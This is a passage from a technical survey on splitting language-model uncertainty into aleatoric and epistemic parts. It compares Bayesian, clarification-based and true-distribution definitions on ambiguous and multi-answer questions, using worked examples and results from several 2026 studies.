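Tomov and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which is further trained to follow requests. They measured concordance, the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also has the higher KL(p*‖p), on the same scale as AUROC. Their 2,000 questions with one right answer came from the quiz dataset TriviaQA. The table gives the range across the six models.

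| Score | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| SAR (entropy weighted by relevance) | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Small neural-network probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
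| Ensemble mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

The ensemble consisted of the three different models, treated as if they were draws from one posterior. It had the most consistent scores on TriviaQA but was no better than guessing on MAQA*. It is a rough test of the Bayesian approach because it has only three members, which differ in design and training data, but it does use separately trained language models.

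Tomov and colleagues describe performance on the ambiguous datasets as close to random, which is fair for MAQA* but too strong for AmbigQA*. With 2,553 questions, a random score would usually fall within about 0.01 of 0.5, so the 0.67 on AmbigQA* is clearly better than chance. They also tested whether semantic entropy could separate questions with more than 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty from the rest. With Gemma's base model, it scored 0.93 on TriviaQA, 0.56 on MAQA* and 0.75 on AmbigQA*. They attribute the better results on AmbigQA* largely to questions that resemble single-answer questions because one answer has nearly all the probability.

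As Gemma's base model grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's concordance rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often have learned none of the answers and guess, which raises both their entropy and their divergence from the truth. Larger models have learned more of the answers, so their entropy increasingly reflects the number of correct answers.

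Instruction tuning caused a different problem. On most questions, the tuned models gave the same answer every time, even when several were right. Their entropy on those questions was zero, so it could not rank them, yet their average divergence was higher than that of the base models.

Errors in the estimate of p* could also have lowered the scores. Tomov and colleagues repeated the tests with the other two corpora and found similar results, with semantic entropy on Gemma's base model scoring between 0.53 and 0.55 on MAQA* and between 0.60 and 0.66 on AmbigQA*. They also treated the Wikipedia counts as uncertain, which lowered the scores further, and took this as support for their conclusion. But making the target noisier tends to push any score towards 0.5, so a more accurate p* could still raise the scores.

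### Testing errors instead of divergence

TriviaQA and MAQA* contain different questions, so ambiguity may not explain the whole drop between them. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Nakov and Panov, 2026) reduces this problem with 539 matched sets of three questions. One version has a single right answer. Another accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out so much context that nobody could answer it without clarification. People checked every question.

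They also test whether uncertainty scores rank wrong answers above right ones, counting any valid answer as right. They measure this with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The ratios are averages over five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
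|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Number of distinct answers | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 methods did worse on average when several answers were right, but none fell to chance. Entropy can therefore still detect wrong answers, despite the near-random results on MAQA*. If a tuned model always says "heat" and that is one of the right answers, its low entropy counts as a success in this test but as a failure when the target is KL(p*‖p). With Qwen 2.5 14B, however, seven of the 16 methods scored slightly higher on questions with several right answers.

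Estimated uncertainty is too high when a question has several right answers and too low when the question is unclear. If N answers are equally valid and the model knows them all, each has probability 1/N, so a correct answer has an uncertainty of log₂ N bits. Wang and Ni (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, likewise find that estimated confidence falls as the number of correct answers grows, even though accuracy rises. On unclear questions, models almost never asked for clarification and usually settled on one reading, as they do on the original AmbigQA, so their uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Goloburda and colleagues also ran a smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, using only methods that don't need token probabilities, and found the same decline.

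Tomov and colleagues suggest changing how models are trained, for example by having them predict several answers jointly. In *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question. If the model has learned the true distribution, seeing the first answer should not change its prediction of the second, so any change shows that it has more to learn. Iterative prompting uses the same reasoning, but ordinary language models are not trained to treat an earlier answer as an independent answer to the same question. Training on pairs requires data with two independent answers to each question, which ordinary text rarely provides.

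## The definitions applied to the same four questions

The Bayesian decomposition separates out the part of an entropy that comes from not knowing the parameters θ, and the clarification-based decomposition does the same for the reading C of the question. A formula that includes both unknowns shows which uncertainty each definition counts as aleatoric and which as epistemic.

### One identity for both splits

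Imagine drawing one plausible network from the posterior, drawing a reading of the question x with the weights that this network gives the readings, and then drawing the network's answer under that reading. This procedure defines a joint distribution of θ, C and the answer Y. Splitting its entropy takes a single rule, a form of the chain rule that *Generative Residual Factorization* (2026) applies to predicting sequences. For any variables A, B and Z,

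H(A|B) = I(A;Z|B) + H(A|B,Z)

The uncertainty about A is the part that learning Z would remove, on average, plus the part that would stay. Applying the rule to the answer and the reading gives

H(Y|x) = I(Y;C|x) + H(Y|x,C)

which is the clarification-based decomposition. Applying it again to the last term, this time with θ, gives the full identity:

H(Y|x) = I(Y;C|x) + I(Y;θ|x,C) + E[H(Y|x,C,θ)]

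The first term on the right is the disagreement term from input clarification ensembling. The second is the disagreement between networks for a fixed reading. The third is the spread in one network's answers to one clarified question, averaged over networks and readings. Under the clarification-based labels, the first term is aleatoric and the other two are epistemic. Hou and colleagues keep θ constant, so in their experiments the second term is zero and the third is the whole remainder. Comparing the definitions requires applying their formula to the average over networks rather than to a single network.

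The order of the two steps is arbitrary. Taking out θ first gives

H(Y|x) = I(Y;θ|x) + I(Y;C|x,θ) + E[H(Y|x,C,θ)]

Here I(Y;θ|x) is the Bayesian epistemic term, so the Bayesian aleatoric term must be I(Y;C|x,θ) + E[H(Y|x,C,θ)]. The last term appears in both expansions, but it is aleatoric under the Bayesian definition and epistemic under the clarification-based one.

### When the two splits match

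Subtracting one aleatoric term from the other gives

Bayesian − clarification-based = E[H(Y|x,C,θ)] + I(Y;C|x,θ) − I(Y;C|x)

The two splits therefore match if the last term of the identity is zero and I(Y;C|x) = I(Y;C|x,θ). The first condition means that every network answers a clarified question with certainty. The second means that the reading is as informative about the answer when we don't know which network is answering as when we do.

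This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because two differences can cancel. Suppose someone asks for an actor in *The Jungle Book* without saying which film. Half the plausible networks always answer about the 1967 film and half about the 2016 film, and each names one of two members of that film's cast with equal probability. The total uncertainty is 2 bits, and both definitions split it into 1 bit aleatoric and 1 bit epistemic. However, the aleatoric bit comes from the choice of actor under the Bayesian definition and from the choice of film under the clarification-based one.

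Such a coincidence is impossible if all the networks give the readings the same weights. The reading is then independent of θ, and knowing θ cannot make the answer less informative about the reading, so I(Y;C|x,θ) is at least as large as I(Y;C|x). Neither part of the difference can be negative, so the splits match only when both parts are zero. Otherwise, the Bayesian aleatoric term is larger.

The second half of the condition can fail even when every network is certain about every clarified question. Tang and colleagues ask who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* (Holloway in the 1967 film, Johansson in the 2016 film). Suppose half the networks have learned the correct names, half have swapped them, and all give the two films equal weight. Every network then splits its answer to the original question evenly between the two names, so the Bayesian decomposition gives 1 bit aleatoric and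 none epistemic. After clarification, half the networks give the right name and half the wrong one. The disagreement term is zero, and the clarification-based decomposition counts the whole bit as epistemic. Clarifying the question therefore exposes an error that can't be found here by comparing the networks' answers to the original question.

### The four cases

The table applies three definitions to four questions. In every case, the average prediction is an even split between two answers, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The second column lists the three terms of the identity in order, and the columns after it give aleatoric, then epistemic uncertainty. For the true-distribution decomposition, the model is the average of the networks, and half the people who ask about *The Jungle Book* mean one film and half mean the other.

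| Case | Terms of the identity | Bayesian | Clarification-based | True-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" Every network gives the two films equal weight. | 1, 0, 0 | 1/0 | 1/0 | 1/0 |
| 2. "Will this fair coin land heads or tails?" Every network gives each side 50%. | 0, 0, 1 | 1/0 | 0/1 | 1/0 |
| 3. "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?" Half the networks are certain it was Holloway, half that it was Johansson. | 0, 1, 0 | 0/1 | 0/1 | 0/1 |
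| 4. The question from case 1. Half the networks always assume the 1967 film, half the 2016 film. | 1, 0, 0 | 0/1 | 1/0 | 1/0 |

All three definitions agree in cases 1 and 3, where the matching condition holds. The uncertainty is aleatoric when every network treats an ambiguous question as ambiguous, and epistemic when confident networks contradict each other on a clear question.

In case 2 the networks have learned everything that can be learned about the coin, but the clarification-based labels count the uncertainty as epistemic because there is nothing to clarify. The same thing can happen with any clear question that has several right answers, such as a request to name one princess in *Frozen*. If a network has learned both names and spreads its answers across them, that spread counts as epistemic when the clarifying model adds nothing to the request, but as aleatoric when it adds "the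 older sister" and "the younger sister".

Tang and colleagues' definition of a clarification doesn't settle which is right, because they acknowledge that a text could meet their requirements and still have an unrelated meaning. "The toss that lands heads" leaves one valid answer, so it arguably qualifies as a clarification of the coin question, which would move the bit from epistemic to aleatoric. But it reveals the outcome instead of explaining what the user meant.

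Cases 1 and 4 have the same three terms but opposite Bayesian splits. In case 4, each network always answers under one reading, so all the variation is between networks and the Bayesian decomposition classifies it as epistemic. Across all the networks, the reading still determines the answer, so the variation is aleatoric under the clarification-based labels.

This result for case 4 also assumes that each network would answer correctly if the user specified the other film. If each network has learned about only one of the films and gives the same name regardless of the clarification, the clarification-based split changes to 0/1, like the Bayesian one. The true-distribution split stays at 1/0 because the average prediction still matches the answers users want.

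Hou and colleagues themselves describe aleatoric uncertainty as the fundamental uncertainty in the true distribution of answers, often measured by its entropy, and offer the disagreement term as an estimate of the part due to input ambiguity. By that standard, the last column of the table is the target. The clarification-based split misses it in case 2 and the Bayesian split misses it in case 4. (Tomov and colleagues, who use the same standard, set aside ambiguity that a clarification could resolve, so cases 1 and 4 stretch their definition beyond its intended use.)

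### One network that doesn't know

Case 3 assumed several networks with different predictions, but a user normally has only one. Suppose this network answers "Holloway" half the time and "Johansson" half the time when asked about the 1967 film. The Bayesian decomposition gives 1/0, because there is no other network whose predictions could differ. The clarification-based and true-distribution decompositions still give 0/1, which is sensible for a question with one right answer.

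This is a point in favour of the prompting definitions. If each clarified question has exactly one correct answer, as Tang and colleagues require, randomness in the world adds nothing to the last term of the identity. Any remaining spread must come from the network's failings or from the way the program samples its answers. For a single network and well-clarified factual questions, "epistemic" is therefore a better label for the last term than "aleatoric".

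The clarification method does not detect ignorance here. The same network would also give a coin flip 50/50 odds, and the method would count that one bit of uncertainty as epistemic too. Tomov and colleagues proved that no score computed from one prediction can tell these situations apart. With one network and nothing to clarify, the Bayesian formula always counts the uncertainty as aleatoric, and the clarification-based formula always counts it as epistemic. Which default does less harm depends on whether people mostly ask questions with one right answer or with several.

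Adding more networks restores the Bayesian result for case 3 only if the networks fail in different ways. If every network gives Holloway and Johansson equal probability, their disagreement is still zero, even though they all have the same gap in their knowledge. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) argues that this is a general limit of ensembles. Networks of the same size and design share errors caused by their limited capacity, and these errors stay in the average entropy, which the Bayesian formula counts as aleatoric.

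To measure the size of the problem for next-word prediction, they divided each network's avoidable loss (its divergence from the true distribution) into a part that averaging several networks removes and a part that remains. Only the first part shows up as disagreement among the networks. For one family of networks, trained on the same web text with different random seeds, their fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the first part by about 31% and the second by about 42%. Disagreement should therefore reveal a larger share of the avoidable loss in larger models. The size of that share is uncertain, because estimating it requires knowing how much loss even a perfect model would have.

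The original experiments on input clarification ensembling did not settle whether the spread that remains after clarification tracks ignorance in practice. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi came close to testing this in *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (2026). They took 300 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, gave five models two or three of the human clarifications for each, and sampled three answers per clarification. They counted a question as a failure if fewer than 80% of its answers matched the right answer for the clarification given. Their instability score, which measures variation among answers to the same clarification, detected failures with an AUROC of 0.627 across the five models, compared with 0.550 for the entropy of all the answers together.

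The result ranged from 0.506 for Qwen3 to 0.770 for Kimi K2. Among questions with above-median total entropy, models answered 56.6% correctly when instability was low and 21.1% when it was high. Variation within a reading therefore provides some information about which questions a model gets wrong that total entropy doesn't.

Instability, however, is not exactly the remainder in the identity at the start of this section. That identity holds for ordinary entropy, but Ziletti and D'Ambrosi use an entropy based on graded similarity between answers, for which the chain rule fails. When they tried to get the remainder by subtracting the entropy of the readings from the joint entropy of readings and answers, the result was negative in 53% of the AmbigQA cases. They therefore first remove the similarity between answers that the readings explain, then compute the entropy of what is left.

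### Demonstrations in place of clarifications

The chain rule holds for any variable, so a set of demonstrations can replace C in the identity. Ling and colleagues call the disagreement between sets aleatoric and the average entropy for one set epistemic. Suppose the question is about a fair coin and each demonstration describes an earlier toss. A network that has learned the coin is fair answers 50/50 whichever tosses the prompt contains, so their labels give 0 bits of aleatoric and 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, the same reversal as in case 2.

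If the network instead estimates the coin's bias from the demonstrations, the split changes slightly. Suppose each set contains five tosses and the network uses Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/7 after k heads. Some sets contain more heads than others by chance, so the "aleatoric" part, which measures disagreement between sets, rises from zero to 0.08 bits. The average entropy, which is the "epistemic" part, is 0.92 bits. The 0.08 bits come from which tosses happened to be in the prompt, and the unpredictability of the next toss is still almost entirely counted as "epistemic".

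Ling and colleagues avoid such cases by limiting their method to deterministic tasks, such as text classification. That restriction does not help with case 1. Four sets of examples about other films would leave the question about the snake just as ambiguous. If the network answers 50/50 after every set, the split is again 0/1, although all three definitions in the table give 1/0. Demonstrations reveal this kind of ambiguity only when some support one reading and some support the other.

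### The consistency assumption

The identity needs a single joint distribution, and this puts a condition on the network's answers. For each network, the answer to the original question must equal the average of its answers to the clarified questions, weighted by how likely the network considers each reading:

p(Y|x,θ) = Σ_c p(c|x,θ) p(Y|x⊕c,θ)

This is the law of total probability, and all four cases in the table satisfy it. In case 4, each network gives one film a weight of 1 and the other 0.

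Hou and colleagues don't need the assumption for their own formula, which splits the entropy of the pooled prediction. The Bayesian formula splits the entropy of the prediction for the original question, so if the two predictions differ, the formulas split different totals.

The original experiments contain evidence that they differ. Under the assumption, the disagreement term is one part of the entropy of the answers to the original questions, so it could never exceed that entropy. For the ambiguous AmbigQA questions, the entropy averaged 0.47, but the disagreement term averaged 0.67 with GPT-4's clarifications and 1.52 with the human ones. For the ambiguous instructions in AmbigInst, the entropy averaged 0.50 and the disagreement term 0.75. Sampling error from using only ten answers is unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

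Real models can violate the assumption. Goloburda and colleagues found that they tend to commit to one reading of an unclear question even when they could answer others. Models can also assign high probability to a generic answer that fits several readings, though they would not give that answer to a more specific question. The readings and their weights also come from the clarifying model, and these weights may not match those implicit in the answering model's behaviour.

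Ordinary training also doesn't explicitly enforce the law of total probability. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether leading models obey this law when they have to infer a hidden cause from evidence. It notes that if a predictor violates the law, its answers depend on how someone divides up the question. It also cites earlier research showing that language models' stated probabilities violate even simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1.

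Suppose a single network gives Johansson a probability of 0.99 and Holloway 0.01 when asked about the snake, but answers correctly and with certainty when told which film. The Bayesian split is 0.08 bits aleatoric and 0 epistemic. With one clarification for each film, the clarification-based split is 1 and 0. The true-distribution split is 1 and 2.33, because the network gives a probability of only 0.01 to an answer that half the users want. The definitions now disagree about the total (0.08, 1 and 3.33 bits) as well as the labels. Current models treat ambiguous questions more like this than like case 1.

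### A three-way split

The identity has three terms, so a natural response is to give each its own name and stop forcing them into two categories. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, propose a split of this kind, into input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and decoding randomness. They compute a semantic entropy for each source by varying one thing and holding the rest fixed:

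- **Input ambiguity:** GPT-5-nano writes five paraphrases of the question, and the model gives one answer to each.
- **Knowledge gaps:** Five versions of the model each answer the original question once. The versions differ in their LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that the researchers train with different random seeds while the original weights stay fixed.
- **Decoding randomness:** One model answers the original question five times, usually at a temperature of 0.7.

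For the first two scores, the model always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so that sampling adds no variation.

Despite their similar names, these scores don't follow the three terms closely. The input score measures sensitivity to wording rather than I(Y;C|x). The paraphrases are supposed to preserve the question's meaning, so they also preserve its ambiguity. All five paraphrases of the question about the snake would leave the film open, and the input score would be zero in cases 1 and 4 unless a change in wording made a network switch from one film to the other. The paper's main illustration is a clear question about which Lloyd Webber musical opened in the United States on a particular date, yet its input score is 0.72.

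The knowledge score compares versions of the model with different parameters, as I(Y;θ|x,C) does, but without clarifying the question first. It is therefore closer to the Bayesian epistemic term, I(Y;θ|x), and would flag case 4 as a knowledge gap. It also does not measure how confident each version is. Five versions that all favour the same answer by 51 to 49 score zero, as do five that are certain of it.

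The decoding score includes all the spread in one network's answers, so it corresponds roughly to I(Y;C|x,θ) plus the last term, which together make up the Bayesian aleatoric term for a single network. It would be high in case 1, in case 2 and for the single network that doesn't know who voiced the snake in 1967. It also depends on the temperature the researchers choose. Taparia and colleagues acknowledge that the sources interact and describe their framework as a diagnostic tool, not a way to divide one total into parts that add up.

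They tested how well each score detects wrong answers to quiz questions from TriviaQA and arithmetic problems from GSM8K. The AUROCs were as follows.

| Dataset | Model | Input ambiguity | Knowledge gaps | Decoding randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

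On TriviaQA, the knowledge score was no better than guessing, even though most of these questions have one clear answer and missing knowledge should be the main cause of errors. The adapters are probably the reason. The researchers trained each one for a single pass over the data, and it changed only a small part of the network, so the five versions may rarely have given different answers. The score would then be the same for nearly every question, which would explain the AUROC of almost exactly 0.5.

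Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that LoRA adapters produce far less disagreement than separate training runs. According to the fitted curve, networks that shared the first 62.5% of their training and then trained separately with all their weights updated kept only about 30% of the disagreement between independently trained networks. Adapters added at the same point produced between a quarter and half as much disagreement as those networks. These were small character-level models, so the exact figures may not apply to Llama or Gemma. But the adapters in both studies start from one already trained network, so they share most of its gaps.

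The other two scores did detect errors on TriviaQA, probably by picking up missing knowledge. A model that has firmly learned a fact tends to give the same answer across rewordings and repeated samples, while a model that is guessing is more likely to change its answer. Taparia and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about factual recall often appears as variation between samples. When they sorted the TriviaQA questions by both scores, the failure rate was 17% where both were low and 83% where both were high.

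They also tracked the two scores across five sizes of Gemma 3. Performance showed no steady trend, but the decoding score was the better error detector at 1 billion parameters and the input score was better at 12 and 27 billion. They took this to mean that larger models are more sensitive to wording. It could equally mean that larger models repeat their wrong answers more consistently, which would weaken the decoding score even if the models were no more sensitive to wording.

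The arithmetic results are hard to interpret. With Gemma 3 27B, the input score tended to be higher, meaning more uncertain, for right answers than for wrong ones. When the score was treated as a predicted failure rate, its calibration error was 0.92. An error that large means the score predicted failure on almost every problem while the model was nearly always right, or the reverse. Something may have gone wrong in grouping or marking the long worked solutions. The paper describes two marking rules, one based on word overlap and the other on whether the two texts imply each other.

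The labels matter because Taparia and colleagues recommend a different remedy for each: a clarifying question for input ambiguity, retrieval or more data for knowledge gaps, and a different sampling method for decoding randomness. For the network that is split evenly over the 1967 film, only the decoding score is sure to be high, so the remedy would be to change the sampling method. Greedy decoding would reduce that score to zero, but the network would then give the same name every time, whether or not it was right.

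## Whether ambiguity can be called irreducible

No amount of training would tell a model which *Jungle Book* film a user has in mind, but the user could say which in one sentence. Some researchers call ambiguity aleatoric because training can't remove it, while others call it epistemic because a clarifying question can. Both sides mostly accept I(Y;C|x) as a measure of ambiguity, but they disagree over which actions count when deciding whether uncertainty is reducible. The table shows how much the classification depends on the action.

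| Uncertainty about | More training data helps | Asking the user helps | Looking it up helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which film the user means | No | Yes | No |
| Who voiced the snake in 1967 | Yes | No | Yes |
| The next toss of a fair coin | No | No | No |

### Epistemic as reducible by a stated experiment

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues argue that Hou and colleagues contradict themselves. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible by definition, yet Hou and colleagues call ambiguity aleatoric and then suggest reducing it by asking the user for clarification.

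Their alternative, Bayesian Modeling of Experiments, builds on Lindley's work from 1956. An experiment here is anything with an outcome Λ that someone could observe. On average, observing it would reduce uncertainty about the answer by

I(Y;Λ|x) = H(Y|x) − E_λ[H(Y|x,λ)]

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call this amount epistemic and the rest aleatoric, both relative to that experiment. If the experiment is learning the parameters, the result is the Bayesian decomposition. If it is asking for a clarification, the result is the disagreement term of Hou and colleagues, relabelled as epistemic. In active learning, the experiment is labelling more data, so "data uncertainty" is epistemic, although the phrase usually means aleatoric uncertainty.

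Hou and colleagues could reply that by "irreducible" they mean that training cannot reduce the ambiguity, which would remove the contradiction. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object to the label but endorse the formula, so their objection does not affect what Hou and colleagues measured.

The definition separates reducible from irreducible uncertainty only once the experiment is specified. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that a coin toss becomes more predictable if someone measures the coin's physical state. If the experiment reveals the answer itself, I(Y;Λ|x) equals H(Y|x), and all the uncertainty is epistemic.

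The formula also gives an average reduction in uncertainty, and a particular reply can increase it. Suppose a model gives one reading a weight of 0.8 and is certain of the answer under it. Under the other reading, it gives that answer and a second one equal probability. The total entropy is 0.469 bits, and asking the user which reading they meant removes 0.269 bits on average. But if the user chooses the less likely reading, the entropy rises to 1 bit.

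This matters for a second proposal by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, to select the clarification c that maximises H(Y|x) − H(Y|x,c). In the example, this rule would always select the first reading, whatever the user meant. To choose a question this way, a system must average the reduction in entropy over the user's possible replies.

### Prompt templates and the uncertainty left over

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply the same reasoning to prompt templates, the fixed wording around an input, such as "Is this review positive or negative?" *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) had proposed a way to choose a template without knowing the right answers. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues put many inputs into each template and score it by subtracting the average entropy of the predictions from the entropy of the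 average prediction. A template scores well if the model gives confident answers that differ between inputs. Their experiments supported the hypothesis that high-scoring templates are more accurate.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues interpret this score as the uncertainty that choosing a template would remove. Their derivation treats the entropy of the average prediction as approximately equal to the average entropy, but the score is the difference between them, so the approximation is accurate only when the score is close to zero. For example, if a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for one review and 0.1 for another, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, the average entropy is 0.469 bits and the score is 0.531 bits.

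Sorensen and colleagues hold the template fixed and vary the input. To measure uncertainty due to templates, one would hold the review fixed and vary the template. If one template gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1 for the same review, the choice of template contributes 0.531 bits of uncertainty. The framework can describe this quantity, but Sorensen and colleagues computed a different one.

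For several sources together, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtract everything that clarifications (A), templates (B) and in-context examples (E) could remove:

leftover = H(Y|x) − I(Y;A,B,E|x)

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty "effectively aleatoric", meaning that clarifications, templates and examples can't reduce it. If none of these changes the answer of the single network that is split evenly over who voiced the snake in 1967, the whole bit of uncertainty is effectively aleatoric. If the developer adds a search tool to the list, the same bit becomes epistemic. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to think of the sources in advance.

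They also state that if the three sources are independent given the input, their separate contributions add up to the joint one, but this is not true in general. Suppose one template leads a model to name the right voice actor for each film, and another leads it to swap the two names. Knowing only the film leaves the answer at 50/50, as does knowing only the template, so each contributes zero. Knowing both settles the answer and removes 1 bit of uncertainty. Adding the separate contributions would label that bit irreducible, although it is fully reducible.

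Sources of uncertainty that aren't independent can produce the opposite error. In case 4 above, half the networks always assume the 1967 film and half the 2016 film. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, and either clarifying the question or learning which network is answering removes all of it.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also give a lower bound on the leftover uncertainty, using a hypothetical variable Ψ that carries the combined effect of all three sources. The sources can't provide more information about the answer than Ψ does, so the leftover uncertainty is at least H(Y|x) − I(Y;Ψ|x). If this bound is high, a system has good reason to abstain. They call the setting oversimplified and leave open how to construct Ψ for a real system.

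### Whether a clarified question is a new question

A defender of the aleatoric label can argue that asking a clarifying question doesn't reduce the uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues set out the argument with x_t as the whole conversation up to turn t. When the user adds "the 1967 one", the model receives a different input, x_{t+1}, which has its own aleatoric uncertainty. The uncertainty given x_t is still 1 bit, so on this view the apparent reduction is a "paradoxical illusion".

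The argument fits the Bayesian formula, which holds x fixed, but the same reasoning would make epistemic uncertainty irreducible too. More training data produces a new posterior, p(θ|D′), but doesn't change the epistemic uncertainty given the old data D. Treating a longer input as a new problem, but a larger dataset as progress on the old one, therefore needs further justification. For an image classifier, the distinction is justified because the photograph is all anyone has to classify, while the developer can collect more photographs for training. A chatbot user, however, can easily add a sentence to the conversation but can't retrain the model.

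Kirchhof and colleagues consider the opposite reading equally defensible. Even at x_t, the chatbot can ask a question or search for information, so its uncertainty is reducible and therefore epistemic. They adapt this argument from engineering. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. In a conversation, the uncertainty would be epistemic while the chatbot still plans to ask questions, aleatoric once it stops, and epistemic again if it then generates another question. According to Kirchhof and colleagues, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen conclude that modellers choose the label subjectively and use it to tell others which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

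Suppose a company uses one model both in a chat window and to answer stored questions overnight. Ambiguity is epistemic in the chat window, where the model can ask the user what they meant, and aleatoric overnight, when there is nobody to ask. I(Y;C|x) is the same in both settings, so reporting it with the available actions is more informative than either label.

The choice isn't entirely subjective, however, because modellers choose which actions to consider but can be wrong about what those actions will achieve. Kirchhof and colleagues note that the user may not know the missing information either. For example, a user may not remember which film they saw. A modeller who planned to ask the user would call this ambiguity epistemic, but asking wouldn't reduce it.

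Kirchhof and colleagues propose a separate category, underspecification uncertainty, which covers two situations. The model may not know what task the user wants done, or it may know the task but lack some detail, such as the country in a question about a film's release date. For an unknown task t, they write

p(y|x) = ∫ p(y|t) p(t|x) dt

This is the law of total probability with tasks in place of readings, so the clarification-based decomposition still applies. The advantage of the new name is that it implies nothing about reducibility. They still see a use for "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in training and active learning, as long as authors define them. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* makes much the same argument and recommends classifying uncertainty by its source and by the task the estimate is meant to help with.

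### INTENT-SIM and the value of asking

A system that decides when to ask for clarification has to estimate how much asking would help, whether the ambiguity is called aleatoric or epistemic. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, aim for a score that rises with the expected improvement in the model's performance after clarification. They call ambiguity aleatoric and describe it as a kind of intrinsic randomness, but one "which we resolve through interaction". The best inputs to ask about have high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty in their sense, meaning that the request is unclear but the model could respond correctly once the user clarified it.

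Their method, INTENT-SIM, has the model write one clarifying question and then answer it ten times as the user. It groups the replies by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and the score is the entropy across the groups. In one example, the model asks whether a question about Whitney Houston's Grammys refers to awards won or nominations. If 80% of the simulated replies are "awards won" and 20% are "nominations", the score is 0.722 bits.

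Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that INTENT-SIM measures total entropy, when the stated goal calls for the expected reduction, I(Y;C|x). They describe the score as the entropy of the final answers, pooled over simulated intentions. The published algorithm never generates those answers. It computes H(C|x), the entropy of the user's replies, which is related to the expected reduction by

I(Y;C|x) = H(C|x) − H(C|x,Y)

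The objection still holds in a modified form, because H(C|x) is only an upper limit on how much we could learn about the answer by asking the user to clarify. If the same actor had voiced the snake in both films, the score could be 1 bit even though asking which film the user meant would not change the answer. The score could also be 1 bit for a model that names Johansson whichever film the user specifies.

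Even I(Y;C|x) doesn't measure how much clarification improves accuracy. Suppose a network confidently swaps the voice actors for the two films and splits its answer evenly when the film is unspecified. Asking which film is meant removes 1 bit of uncertainty, but the network's accuracy falls from 50% to zero.

Zhang and Choi tested INTENT-SIM on questions from AmbigQA, sentence pairs from AmbiEnt, and ambiguous English sentences to translate into French. GPT-3.5 wrote the clarifying questions and replies with access to the possible readings, so the test isolates the decision whether to ask. The AUROCs below measure how well a score identifies inputs where clarification improves the result. The last two columns give the share of the possible improvement that INTENT-SIM captured when it could ask about only 10% or 30% of inputs. Choosing inputs at random would capture about 10% and 30%.

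| Task and model | INTENT-SIM AUROC | Semantic entropy AUROC | Gain from asking on 10% | Gain from asking on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, GPT-3 | 0.512 | 0.531 | 13% | 24% |
| Sentence pairs, Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.531 | 0.467 | 24% | 15% |
| Sentence pairs, Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.544 | 0.525 | 14% | 32% |
| Questions, GPT-3 | 0.628 | 0.625 | 17% | 49% |
| Questions, Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.501 | 0.532 | 6% | 26% |
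| Questions, Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.570 | 0.552 | 11% | 37% |

INTENT-SIM had the highest AUROC of the four methods in four of the six rows, but most of the scores were close to what guessing would give. Its average share of the improvement was 14% with the smaller budget and 31% with the larger one, and the latter is about what random choice would achieve. Zhang and Choi attribute its weak AUROCs to the small number of samples, which gives many inputs the same score.

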